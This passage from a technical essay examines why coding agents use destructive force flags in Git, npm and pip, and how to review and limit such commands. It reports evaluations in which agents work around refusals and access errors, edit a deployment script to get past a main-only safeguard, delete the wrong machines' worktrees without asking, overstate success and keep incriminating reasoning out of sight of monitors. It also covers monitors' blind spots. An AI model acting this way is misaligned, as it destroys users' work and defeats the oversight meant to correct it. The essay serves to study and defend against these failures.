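OpenAI also reports a combined measure, because an agent that refused to touch anything would get a perfect score for avoidance. To pass, the agent has to leave the protected work alone and complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If both measures come from the same runs, Sol left the protected work alone but failed the task in 39% of them.

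An agent can fail this test without using a force flag, because it can destroy a user's edit with `git restore`, with `rm`, or by rewriting the whole file from memory. It could also install every package with `--legacy-peer-deps` and still get full marks, because a mismatched library doesn't overwrite anyone's edits.

### When the task is to undo something

OpenAI tested clean-up tasks separately, and the results are much worse. In these tests, an agent that has been working for a long time has to take back its own changes in a directory that also contains simulated user work. This is close to a user typing "undo that", where a hard reset is the quick and wrong answer. OpenAI gives these scores:

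| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

A perfect reversion removes the agent's changes and leaves the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex almost never managed one, and it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. Yet it scored 0.88, higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, on the ordinary avoidance test, where the task does not ask it to delete anything.

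OpenAI presents GPT-5.5 as a significant improvement, and its score for perfect reversion did rise from 0.18 to 0.52. Most of that gain came from undoing the agent's own work more completely. The score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, so GPT-5.5 still failed to protect it in 43% of these tests. OpenAI chose long, difficult sessions for this evaluation and did not label the user's edits. The agent's task is much easier when a developer commits their work before asking for an undo.

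This 0.52 measures reverting changes. The later combined score of 0.44 for GPT-5.5 also comes from a section on avoiding accidental destruction, but it measures finishing a task without overwriting other work, so it is not a correction of the 0.52.

### What models do after a refusal

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Two tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are closer to the situation of a rejected Git push. Both begin just after something has stopped the agent, and OpenAI looks at what it does next.

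In the first test, a second model called Auto-review has just denied the agent's request. Auto-review is part of Codex and checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. The denial includes an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries the same kind of command or exploits a weakness in the reviewer's setup. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying. Astra made no such attempt.

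In the second test, the barrier comes from the working environment, for example as an "AccessDenied" error. Sol looked for another way to carry out the prohibited action in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

Sol nearly always obeyed a reviewer that told it not to try again, but usually worked around an error message. The messages from Git, npm and pip look more like those error messages than like a reviewer's instructions. npm's `ERESOLVE` error and pip's `externally-managed-environment` error include the option that bypasses them, so an agent that treats error messages as obstacles wouldn't have to search for one.

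These results are only a reason to suspect that Sol would often use force flags with these tools, because neither test is about version control or packages. An access restriction forbids an action, whereas a rejected push usually has a legitimate fix that gets the commits onto the server. A model might ignore an access restriction and still choose `git fetch` after a rejected push. OpenAI also describes most of the barriers as low-stakes, and it ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

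The Astra results are somewhat more credible because OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned them. Later in September, OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of the tests. Sol failed the Auto-review test in 7.3% of runs, and Astra failed the warnings test in 17.4%. The changes in failure rates are small compared with the differences between the models.

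A third set of tests has the agent work in email, messaging, sales and project management software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes easy. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none that OpenAI recorded. When the models were given the default rules on asking users for confirmation, Sol's rate was also 0.0%. Deleting the wrong customer record is somewhat like resetting the wrong Git branch, but an agent that is careful with records may still treat uncommitted files as disposable.

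### Replayed coding sessions

Planted traps show how a model handles a problem but not how often the problem comes up. To measure that, OpenAI replays real coding sessions from its own staff. It removes the last turn of a session and has the new model produce that turn instead. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so the new model can't damage anything real. A monitor, also a language model, then rates the result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what the user wanted.

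Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI compared its models on matched sets of tasks:

| Comparison | Tasks | Flags at severity 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 (0.063%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 54,218 | 73 (0.135%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 (0.083%) |
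| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 50,319 | 66 (0.131%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol had about one serious flag in 740 tasks, and Astra had about one in 1,600. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly identical, which suggests that the method is fairly stable from one run to the next.

In April, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. That rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.135% three months later. The tasks were different, and by September OpenAI had expanded its list of misaligned behaviors from six categories to 11. However, a direct comparison in July found that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

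Only some of these flagged cases involve force flags. The severity 3 examples include disabling monitoring systems and uploading private data as well as deleting things. Using a force flag could also be rated below severity 3. A hard reset that destroyed a morning's work would probably reach that level, but `npm install --force` might get a lower rating or none. Lower-severity behavior was flagged far more often, in 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra, but mostly for things like overstating confidence or success. The rate of force flag use could be higher or lower than any of these numbers.

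OpenAI published a case from its monitoring of staff use in which a user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them by name where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and "force-removed worktrees". A worktree is an additional working directory attached to a Git repository, and Git normally refuses to remove one with uncommitted changes. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone.

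An agent can also get past a check without a force flag. In another case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from `main`, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again. OpenAI rated this severity 3.

OpenAI grouped GPT-5.5's flagged sessions by type, and one type that had become more common since GPT-5.4 Thinking was the model treating existing work as its own. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to avoid a hard reset, which would appear to discard only its own changes.

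#### How far to trust the replays

The simulation isn't perfect, but its replayed sessions are hard to tell from real ones. OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one replayed session. The model chose the replay in 42% of the GPT-5.6 Sol comparisons and 42.6% of those for Astra, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. A better judge might identify the real sessions more reliably.

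Models can also notice that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI checked for this effect by excluding every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags. The check doesn't cover tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

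The monitor also makes mistakes. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severity 3, and 97.6% of its ratings were severity 3 or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts, only 69% were. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave severity 3 to fewer than half of the cases it had previously rated that high. It may therefore underrate types of damage that its instructions don't describe.

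The monitor's results also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more openly than GPT-5.5, which makes them easier to spot, but OpenAI cautions that they aren't necessarily more frequent. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which could explain some of its improvement. The effect should be small for commands like a hard reset, since OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are recognizable from the commands alone.

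Finally, the sessions come from OpenAI employees, who are unusually experienced with coding agents and often run the models at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that this setting makes GPT-5.6 Sol more persistent and therefore more likely to overstep. Students and hobbyists work differently, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about the risks of internal use.

Replaying only the last turn may also miss problems that build up over a long session. OpenAI tested for this by giving dots, its always-on agents based on Astra, a series of related tasks with changing limits. Moderate breaches of those limits appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Similarly, an agent allowed to reset a branch in the morning might assume it still has that permission in the afternoon.

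### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a group of tests of the model's coding behavior that explicitly covers force-pushing and hard resets. In another group of tests, Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions that included forceful Git operations and had the model choose the next action again.

In a simulated production setting, Anthropic found that Claude took destructive actions at a rate of 0.3%, with a further 0.5% that were ineffective. The 0.3% is not directly comparable with the 17% implied by GPT-5.6 Sol's avoidance score, because OpenAI's test deliberately puts work in the agent's way, and the two companies use different tasks and different definitions of a destructive action.

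The resampled sessions are the most relevant to forced pushes because the situations actually occurred. But they were chosen because someone or something had used force in them, so such situations are much more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The sample can be used to compare how careful models are in the same position, but not to estimate what share of all Claude Code sessions include a forced push.

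### Version conflicts in generated code

For npm and pip, the available studies mostly cover an earlier step, the choice of packages and versions. A model that names an old library from memory can cause the conflict error it later encounters. One study of the library versions that models specify found that, under one of its prompting methods, each model produced between 84 and 249 resolution conflicts that would have stopped the resolver.

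This supports the idea that models run into conflicts partly because they create them, and that some models do so about three times as often as others. It doesn't show how models respond to conflicts, so a model with fewer conflicts could still use force flags more often. For example, a model with 249 conflicts might fix each one by choosing a compatible release, while a model with 84 might use a force flag every time. The version and dependency benchmarks SemVerBench and DepBench don't measure the use of force flags either.

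Version studies are even less informative about `--break-system-packages`, because pip's ownership check doesn't depend on versions. How often a model runs into that check depends mainly on the system it works on.

Tests that score an agent on whether the program runs can also understate the problem. If `npm install --force` produces a project that passes its tests, the agent gets full credit, whether or not it looked at the conflict. Researchers could measure how often models use the flag by running each model many times on simple projects, such as one with the `shop` and `grid-kit` conflict from earlier, and recording its first command after the error. They should include some projects in which a compatible release exists and others in which the user has a good reason to force the install, because a model that never uses the flag isn't necessarily making better decisions.

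### What incident reports can add

Incident reports can reveal behavior that the companies' scores don't list separately, such as the overridden lease and the hard reset during a simple Git question. They also show the order of events, from which researchers learn what to test.

User complaints don't show how often models produce these commands, however. Ten new complaints in a month could mean that a model is producing them more often, or that more people are using it. Several posts may describe the same incident, and some blame the wrong program. In one case, the reporter's own tool was resetting the project every ten minutes.

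Git losses are also likely to dominate any collection of complaints, even if models use force flags far more often with npm. A hard reset that deletes a day's work upsets the user immediately, and they can see which command did it. An install with `--legacy-peer-deps` seems to solve the problem, and if a page breaks three weeks later, the developer will probably file a bug against the library without mentioning the model that chose the flag.

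The cases OpenAI publishes from its monitors have a different bias, because OpenAI selects which ones to publish. They come from a known set of sessions and don't depend on a user noticing the damage and writing about it. But OpenAI summarizes them, and readers can't see the commands. If OpenAI released the logged commands with private details removed, including those from sessions that went well, outside researchers could count force flags directly.

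## Where the habit comes from

An agent's log can show that it responded to an `ERESOLVE` error with `--legacy-peer-deps`, but not why it tried that flag first. The model may have learned the flag from years of online advice, copied it from the error message, or followed an instruction in the project. Its training may also have rewarded only finished tasks. Several of these causes can apply at once, and the remedy depends on which ones do. For example, rewording npm's error message would do little if the model had already learned the command in training.

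### What troubleshooting answers recommend

A troubleshooting answer is a forum answer, tutorial or documentation page that offers a command for a given error message. When local edits block a `git pull`, that command is usually a hard reset. freeCodeCamp's *When do you need to overwrite local files?* recommends `git fetch --all` followed by `git reset --hard`, after a prominent warning that local changes and unpushed commits will be lost. The article credits its advice to a question on Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers.

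Further down, freeCodeCamp shows how to save the commits on a new branch first. It also claims that a reset doesn't affect untracked files, which isn't always true. Tower's *How do I force git pull to overwrite local files?* covers stashing and pulling as well as the hard reset, and adds a backup branch for people who want to keep their commits. Both guides explain the risk, but a reader in a hurry can copy the two commands without the warning, and an agent that outputs only the commands also leaves it out.

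Advice on rejected pushes can be much cruder. jQuery-AZ's *How to Forcefully pull / Overwrite Local Files in Git?* refers readers to `git push origin master --force` when a simple push "is generating errors or warnings". A colleague's new commits can cause such an error, but so can an expired password or a mistyped branch name, which forcing wouldn't fix.

Advice on npm's peer dependency errors often starts with the flag. bobbyhadz opens a 2024 guide by telling readers to use `--legacy-peer-deps`, and FixDevs lists the same flag as "Fix 1". In derickchang's *npm ci failed*, a 2024 thread on Adobe's user forum, a project had React 18.2 but one of its packages needed 16.14. A user called Tethich explained the mismatch correctly, then recommended `--force` or `--legacy-peer-deps`. The forum marks this as the accepted solution, although two weeks later another user asked derickchang whether it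 had helped.

Advice about pip is more divided. Geerling's 2023 post recommends deleting the marker file, links to a Stack Overflow answer and mentions pipx only at the end. He avoided `--break-system-packages` because he found the name "terrifying", but the override he chose instead lasts longer. InventiveHQ's *Fix "error: externally-managed-environment" in pip*, updated in August 2026, recommends a virtual environment or pipx and treats the flag as a last resort. The official ROS documentation recommends the override.

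### How repetition favours a command

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers repeatedly adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. If one command often follows an `ERESOLVE` error in that text, the model learns to give that command a high probability after the error.

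Suppose the training text contains 1,000 answers to this error, and their first recommendations are as follows. The numbers are invented:

| First recommendation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Install a different version of one of the packages | 450 |
| `npm install --legacy-peer-deps` | 350 |
| `npm install --force` | 150 |
| Add an override | 50 |

Changing a version is the most common advice, but `--legacy-peer-deps` may still be the most likely command. The 450 answers that recommend changing a version involve hundreds of different packages and versions, so each exact command appears only once or twice. The 350 answers that recommend the flag all contain the same command, which works as written in any project. A model that had learned only exact strings would give that command a probability of about 35%, and each upgrade command well under 1%.

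Capable models learn patterns as well as strings, so they can adapt a fix to the package named in the error. That fix is still harder to write than a force flag, because the model has to find a compatible version, whereas it can write the flag without finding out anything about the project.

The software that chooses tokens can then exaggerate the difference. If it always picks the most probable token, a command that appeared in 35% of the examples can appear in every reply.

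Forum votes do little to correct this. People usually vote soon after trying an answer, and with `--legacy-peer-deps` the error disappears within a minute. Someone whose page breaks later probably won't go back and change their vote. View counts are even weaker evidence, since they mostly reflect how many people had the problem. Writers also turn upvoted answers into tutorials, which adds more copies of the command to the text that models learn from.

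### A flawed answer that reached chatbots

The closest documented parallel comes from web security. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali et al., 2025) traced a short piece of JavaScript that serves files from a folder over the web. An attacker can put `../` in the address to leave that folder and read private files elsewhere on the server.

The code first appeared around 2010 and spread through GitHub, a copy of Mozilla's developer documentation, Stack Overflow and programming courses. Some developers suspected the flaw, but the code stayed up because others dismissed the concern or nobody demonstrated the attack. One Stack Overflow page containing it has more than 758,000 views. The researchers found 1,756 open-source projects that they could attack.

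Developers probably thought the code was safe because their tests passed. Web browsers and curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages, remove `../` from an address before sending it, so an ordinary test never triggers the flaw. A successful `npm install` can mislead people in a similar way.

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked several chatbots to write a file server, and 76 of the 80 servers were vulnerable. When they followed up by asking the chatbots to make the code secure, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable.

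This shows that popular bad code and bad model output can occur together, even when the user asks for something safe. It doesn't prove that the models copied the code from those sources, because joining a folder name to the requested address is also the obvious way to write such a program. A model might do it without having seen this version. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tutorials or the GitHub projects had more influence, and the chatbots they tested, including GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

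### Other habits that follow popularity

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for familiar tools. The researchers gave eight models Python tasks without naming a library. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't need it. The researchers had told the models to use some external library, which might have encouraged this, but they got similar results with other wordings.

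Twist and colleagues found that models' rankings of the best tools for a project poorly predicted which tools the same models then used. A model that advises against `--break-system-packages` in chat may therefore still use it as an agent. The researchers suggest training data and later fine-tuning as possible causes of these preferences, but didn't measure either.

*Broken by Default* (2026) describes an even wider gap between the flaws models can identify and the flaws they avoid. Much of the C code online calculates how much memory to reserve without checking whether the number is too large for the computer to represent. Models often leave out the check too, and explicit instructions to include it had no measurable effect on those tasks. Yet when models reviewed their own vulnerable code, they identified the problem in 70 of 89 cases. The study proposes that training data causes the consistent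 failures.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports a small but relevant result on commands, from a very small model (600 million parameters) whose training data was 65% code. When a prompt was unrelated to its tools and needed only a written answer, the model answered without calling a tool just 35% of the time. This fell to 9% for conceptual questions that mentioned a security flaw or a shell command. The proposed explanation is that tool calls consist largely of quotation marks, braces and colons, which are common in code and rare in prose.

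Frequency in the training data can also make a model more accurate. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four models on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. The models invented about 13% of their calls to public libraries, compared with 85% of their calls to the project's own code. The public libraries were probably common in the training data, while the private code was presumably absent.

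The same effect puts new remedies at a disadvantage. npm 12 introduced `packageExtensions` in July 2026, so a model trained before then can't have learned it from npm's documentation or from people who used it. Unless the model looks up the current documentation, it can choose only from older options such as `--legacy-peer-deps`, which dates from 2020.

### What the error message contributes

With npm and pip, a model doesn't need to remember the flag because it has just read it. Git's messages are different:

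| Problem | Remedy in the message | Force flag in the message |
|---|---|---|
| npm finds conflicting peer dependencies | Fix the conflict | `--force` or `--legacy-peer-deps` |
| pip finds an externally managed environment | Use `apt`, a virtual environment or pipx | `--break-system-packages` |
| Git rejects a push | Integrate the remote changes | None |
| Local edits block `git pull` | Commit or stash them | None |

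npm's advice to fix the conflict is also much vaguer than the alternative it prints. The message doesn't say which version to install, but it spells out both flags. pip gives detailed instructions for the safer options and puts the flag in a note near the end, with a warning that it can break Python or the operating system. If models simply copied the easiest instruction from a message, they would probably use force flags more often with npm than with pip.

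Models nevertheless use force with Git, where the usual messages don't mention it. In the Cursor incident described earlier, Claude ran a hard reset when the user's project had no error, so it can't have copied the command from an error message. The case of the overridden lease is less clear, because Claude had typed `--force-with-lease` in its previous command and only had to shorten it.

These incidents show that force flags don't come only from error messages, but not how much of the habit comes from memory, because a model could also work out that a hard reset makes local files match the server. The source is even harder to identify with npm and pip, because a model would produce the same command whether it had memorised the flag or just read it in an error message.

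Even reliable rates for each tool wouldn't show whether the wording of error messages leads models to use force flags. If a model forced 50% of its npm conflicts and 3% of its rejected pushes, the wording could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of the repair. The same few commands usually fix a rejected push, while an npm conflict may require research into several packages. OpenAI has also trained its models specifically to protect users' edits, which would lower the Git figure without affecting the npm one.

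The error message and the online advice also partly overlap, because people asking for help paste the whole error into their posts. *Unable to install Qiime2 Studio*, a thread on a forum for biology software, contains npm's complete message, including both flags. Even without replies, the post would give a model another example of those flags appearing after an `ERESOLVE` error.

#### How strongly context can steer a model

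*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) offers some evidence of how much the surrounding text matters. It gave seven older models the beginning of each of a set of functions that called parts of Python libraries, and had them write the next line. The libraries' developers had deprecated some of those parts, meaning that they advised people to stop using them.

The models used the deprecated call in about 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the original function had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the original function had used the replacement. The probabilities that the six open models assigned to the two calls showed the same pattern. The code around the missing line therefore had a large effect, even though the models could evidently produce both versions.

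Across all the functions, the models chose deprecated calls 25% to 38% of the time, close to the 32% share of such calls in the code the researchers had collected. The test questions came from that same collection in the same proportions, so a model that simply followed the context would give a similar result. The match therefore doesn't prove that models reproduce the frequencies in their training data. Some of the functions were probably in that training data as well, in which case the context may have worked partly by triggering recall of the original code.

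Context doesn't always have this effect. *SoK* (2025) gave models either the flawed or the corrected version of 200 functions with known security flaws. Models that saw the corrected code were no less likely to reproduce the flaw. A flag printed in an error message probably has more influence, since the model can copy it directly, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested with npm or pip.

### When training rewards finishing the task

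After pretraining, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score often depends on whether the code passes its tests.

Suppose a model tries to resolve the same npm conflict 100 times (the numbers here are invented). In 80 attempts it upgrades a package, but the new version needs changes to the project's code, and only 56 of these attempts pass the tests. In the other 20 it uses `--legacy-peer-deps`, and 18 pass. Since the flag succeeds 90% of the time and the upgrade 70%, training would tend to make the flag more common, even if the library fails on a page that the tests don't cover.

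Reinforcement learning can only reward commands that the model tries, and pretraining largely determines which commands it tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Models do better after reinforcement learning when they get only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models often catch up when they get many. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a habit of using force flags that the model first learned about from troubleshooting answers.

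Experiments with mathematics problems give this some support. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on collections of solutions written in different styles. Reinforcement learning then made one style dominant, usually the one that had worked best. But doubling the amount of one collection in pretraining made the model settle on that collection's style instead. What a model learns in pretraining can therefore affect which habit later training strengthens, and that habit isn't always the most successful one.

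*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the mix of training tasks matters too. Its models could use two reasoning methods, and the researchers varied the share of problems that suited one method from 50% to 90%. After training, the models used that method in almost exactly the same share of their answers, because they had learned which method suited which problem. If the same applies to commands, a company could reduce careless use of a flag by adding training tasks where the flag makes the tests fail, while tasks where forcing always works would increase it.

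Teaching a model the safer command before reinforcement learning may not be enough. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small model learned a new style of answer from examples, but its original style began to return after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. All these experiments used mathematics or logic puzzles, and none measured what a coding agent does after npm or Git rejects a command.

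### When the project asks for the flag

Sometimes a model uses a force flag because the project already does. An agent working on a robot may set pip's override because ROS's instructions recommend it. In *container*, a change on Debian's code-hosting site, Aasa deliberately makes pip install into a container's system Python. An agent that copied the flag from that change would be following the project's practice rather than its own habit.

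Companies that provide agents can also influence the choice through the environment. Overriding pip's check is reasonable in a container that will be deleted after an hour, so a company could tell its agent to use the flag there. Anthropic's *tools and environments* describes a different approach, in which users can ask Claude to install a package into a managed environment. Claude gets tools from conda-forge, a public package collection, or builds them from source, and it has neither administrator rights nor `apt` in this sandbox.

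A badly prepared environment can push an agent toward using a force flag. *Cannot create Python venv or install packages inside new Docker Sandbox* describes a February 2026 case in which pip's error appeared in a container intended for a Claude agent. Creating a virtual environment, the recommended remedy, also failed because `ensurepip` was missing. An agent there might have tried the remedy first and turned to the flag only when that failed.

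In other cases the project's instructions call for an installation method that doesn't need the flag. lzwjava's *Python Package Installation Mistake* (2026), a page labelled as AI-generated, contains a model's apology for installing packages on a Mac with `--break-system-packages`. The project's README specified conda or micromamba, which create separate environments. The server the model had set up was running, but the model acknowledged that it had used the flag without asking or mentioning the risk.

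That fits the idea that models favour whatever finishes the task, but a model's explanation after the event isn't a reliable account of why it acted. This explanation also describes the flag as a safeguard, when the flag switches the safeguard off, and recommends `pip install --user` as free of system risk, although pip's check blocks that command too.

### When models write the guides

Models can add to the advice that later models learn from. lzwjava's AI-generated guide gets the effect of `--legacy-peer-deps` backwards, based on the false claim that npm versions 3 to 6 installed missing peer dependencies automatically.

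The mistake may come from confusing npm versions, because npm 1 and 2 did install peer dependencies automatically. The guide also suggests `--force` and `--save-dev` as better alternatives, but neither makes the versions compatible. `--save-dev` only records a package as a development dependency.

The guide tells readers to use the flag sparingly and to prefer updating packages. That advice is sound, but a reader who copied the example command would install the project with missing packages. The label at the top helps human readers, but anyone who copies the text elsewhere can leave it out.

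Twist and colleagues warn that models trained on generated code could gradually narrow the range of tools that people use. The range of fixes could narrow in the same way. If a model recommends `--legacy-peer-deps` and people publish that reply on their blogs, the next model is trained on more examples of the flag, even though nobody has checked whether it worked. One guide can't show how common this is. Researchers would need to compare a large sample of pages from before and after chatbots became popular, and identify the generated pages that carry no label.

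### Tests that would separate the causes

Researchers could begin by counting what follows each error message in the text used to pretrain a model, which some developers publish. They should distinguish flags that someone recommends from flags that appear in a pasted error message, and record whether a warning or a safer option comes first. Otherwise, the thread on the biology forum would be counted as advice to force the install.

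Most companies don't publish their training text, but if a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) are available, it may be possible to estimate how often terms appeared in that text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) does this using measurements from inside an open model, OLMo-7B, and then applies the method to another model. The paper tests the method on facts, such as John Lennon's connection to the Beatles, so it would still need to be checked separately on commands.

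A high count still wouldn't prove that the training text caused the habit, since a command might be common because it often works. To test this, researchers could train small models on versions of the same text with the force-flag answers removed, left alone or doubled, much as the *Echo Chamber* experiments varied their mathematics data. If models trained on more examples used the flag more, frequency would be a cause, at least for models of that size.

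The influence of the error message is easier to test. Researchers could give a model the same npm conflict 200 times with the original message and 200 times without the closing lines that name the flags. They could also invent a package manager whose error mentions `--accept-mismatch`, a flag that no model has seen before. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Error message | Runs that used a force flag |
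|---|---|
| npm's original | 120 of 200 |
| npm's, without the flags | 80 of 200 |
| Invented tool, with `--accept-mismatch` | 50 of 200 |
| Invented tool, without a flag | 0 of 200 |

In this example, removing the flags from the printed advice cuts their use from 60% to 40%, so the advice influences the model, but the model also knows the flags from its training. The 50 runs with the invented flag show that reading about an option can be enough to make the model use it. Researchers could run the reverse test with Git by adding a line about `--force` to the message for a rejected push. These tests would not show whether the model picked up the habit seen in the remaining 80 runs from troubleshooting answers or from reinforcement learning.

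To find out which stage of training produced the habit, researchers need versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. They could give both versions the same transcript, ending just after the error, and calculate the probability each assigns to the flag and to the safer command. If the flag's probability rose from 10% to 50%, reinforcement learning would have strengthened a habit the model already had. If it was already 50%, pretraining or early fine-tuning would be the better explanation. The researchers should also collect thousands of replies from the earlier version, because a command it almost never produces can still become common once training starts to reward it.

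## Reviewing and limiting generated force commands

The best time to review a force flag is before the command runs, while the error that led to it is still on the screen. The same steps work for a command in a chat reply, a new line in a Dockerfile or an agent's request for approval:

1. Read the tool's original error, not the agent's summary of it.
2. Name the check that the flag would switch off. If nobody can name it, don't run the command yet.
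3. Look at what would change or disappear.
4. Save a copy that the command can't reach.
5. Try the ordinary repair.
6. If forcing is still necessary, limit it to one branch, one package or one command.
7. Record the reason where the next person will look for it, such as in the pull request.

Saving comes before the repair because merges and upgrades can go wrong too. What to look at and what to save depend on the command:

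| Proposed command | What to look at | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| `git push --force` | Commits on the server that the local branch lacks | The server's version, as a new local branch |
| `git reset --hard` | `git status` and the list of unpushed commits | All uncommitted work, including untracked files, on a temporary branch |
| `npm install` with `--force` or `--legacy-peer-deps` | The packages that disagree, and newer releases of each | `package.json` and the lockfile, in a commit |
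| `pip install --break-system-packages` | The packages that `--dry-run` lists | A snapshot of the machine, if other people depend on it |

### The procedure on a rejected push

The overridden lease in Karakun's account makes a good exercise. This log recreates the situation with invented names and identifiers, and stops where a reviewer could still step in:

```
$ git commit --amend -m "Fix date parsing"
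$ git push --force-with-lease
 ! [rejected]        fix-dates -> fix-dates (stale info)
$ git push --force          (waiting for approval)
```

The words `stale info` mean that the server's `fix-dates` branch isn't where the clone last saw it. The reviewer therefore declines and asks the agent to run this instead:

```
git fetch
git log --format="%h %an %s" HEAD..origin/fix-dates
git branch saved-fix-dates origin/fix-dates
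```

The second command lists the commits that a forced push would drop, with their authors. The third keeps them under a new name.

Suppose the list contains only `8c1d2e7`, the agent's own commit from before the amendment. Merging would bring the old version back alongside its replacement, so forcing is reasonable. The agent can limit it to the commit that the reviewer has just seen:

```
git push --force-with-lease=fix-dates:8c1d2e7 origin fix-dates
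```

If someone else pushes in the meantime, Git rejects this command. A sentence in the pull request is enough of a record: "Replaced 8c1d2e7 to correct its message; nobody else had commits on the branch."

Now suppose the list has a second line, `c35fa90 Priya Handle empty dates`. The agent's forced push would remove Priya's commit from the branch, so the agent should merge `origin/fix-dates` and push normally. The history will contain both versions of the agent's commit, which is untidy but harmless.

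### When forcing saves time

Suppose forcing a command saves 10 minutes compared with the ordinary repair, and a loss wastes 480 minutes, or one working day. Forcing then saves time on average only if the chance of a loss is below 10 ÷ 480, or about 2.1%. Over 100 commands, forcing saves 1,000 minutes, but losses waste an average of 480 minutes if the chance is 1% and 1,440 if it is 3%.

Other circumstances change the answer a great deal. The figures in this table are also assumptions:

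| Situation | Minutes saved | Minutes lost if it goes wrong | Break-even chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, one person's work | 10 | 480 | 2.1% |
| A backup that takes 1 minute to make and 20 to restore | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| A shared branch, with five people losing a day each | 10 | 2,400 | 0.4% |
| A disposable container that takes 5 minutes to rebuild | 10 | 5 | None |

In the container, forcing is worthwhile even if it breaks something every time, unless the team ships the container image, because a fault could then reach users. On the shared branch, the average also doesn't show who loses the time. The agent's user saves ten minutes, but if forcing goes wrong, four or five other people lose a day, so a low chance of loss doesn't justify forcing without asking them.

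Nobody has published the chance of loss for these commands, but a reviewer often doesn't need to guess it. Suppose the chance is 2%, and one minute with `git log` always reveals whether a push would drop someone's work. Always doing the repair takes 10 minutes per push. Forcing without checking loses 9.6 minutes on average (2% of a 480-minute loss). Checking first, and doing the repair only when necessary, takes an average of 1.2 minutes. With these numbers, forcing without checking takes less time on average than checking first only if the chance of loss is below about 0.2%.

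This works well for Git because the log lists what would disappear. It works less well for npm, where a mismatched library may fail only when someone opens the affected page. A fair comparison for npm has to include the time it takes to test that page.

### Refusing the push on the server

The owner of a shared repository can take the decision away from the agent altogether. On a Git server that a team runs itself, two settings in the server's copy of the repository do this:

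```
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

The second setting prevents anyone from deleting a branch and pushing a different history under the same name. Both settings apply to every branch, so developers can no longer tidy up their private branches in that repository. GitHub and similar services offer branch protection, which can instead block forced pushes only to `main` and require every change to `main` to go through a pull request.

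The developer writing for Karakun had left `main` unprotected because pushing small changes directly was convenient. After Claude emptied two repositories, the developer ranked branch protection as the most effective safeguard. Claude's pushes did not need a force flag, but the developer judged that a rule requiring pull requests would have stopped them, because the broken configuration and the mass deletion would both have failed the automatic tests.

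An agent usually pushes with its user's credentials, so it can push directly to `main` if the user can. For important repositories, the developer recommends giving the agent its own account without that permission, which also keeps the agent's mistakes from appearing under the user's name.

### What written instructions achieve

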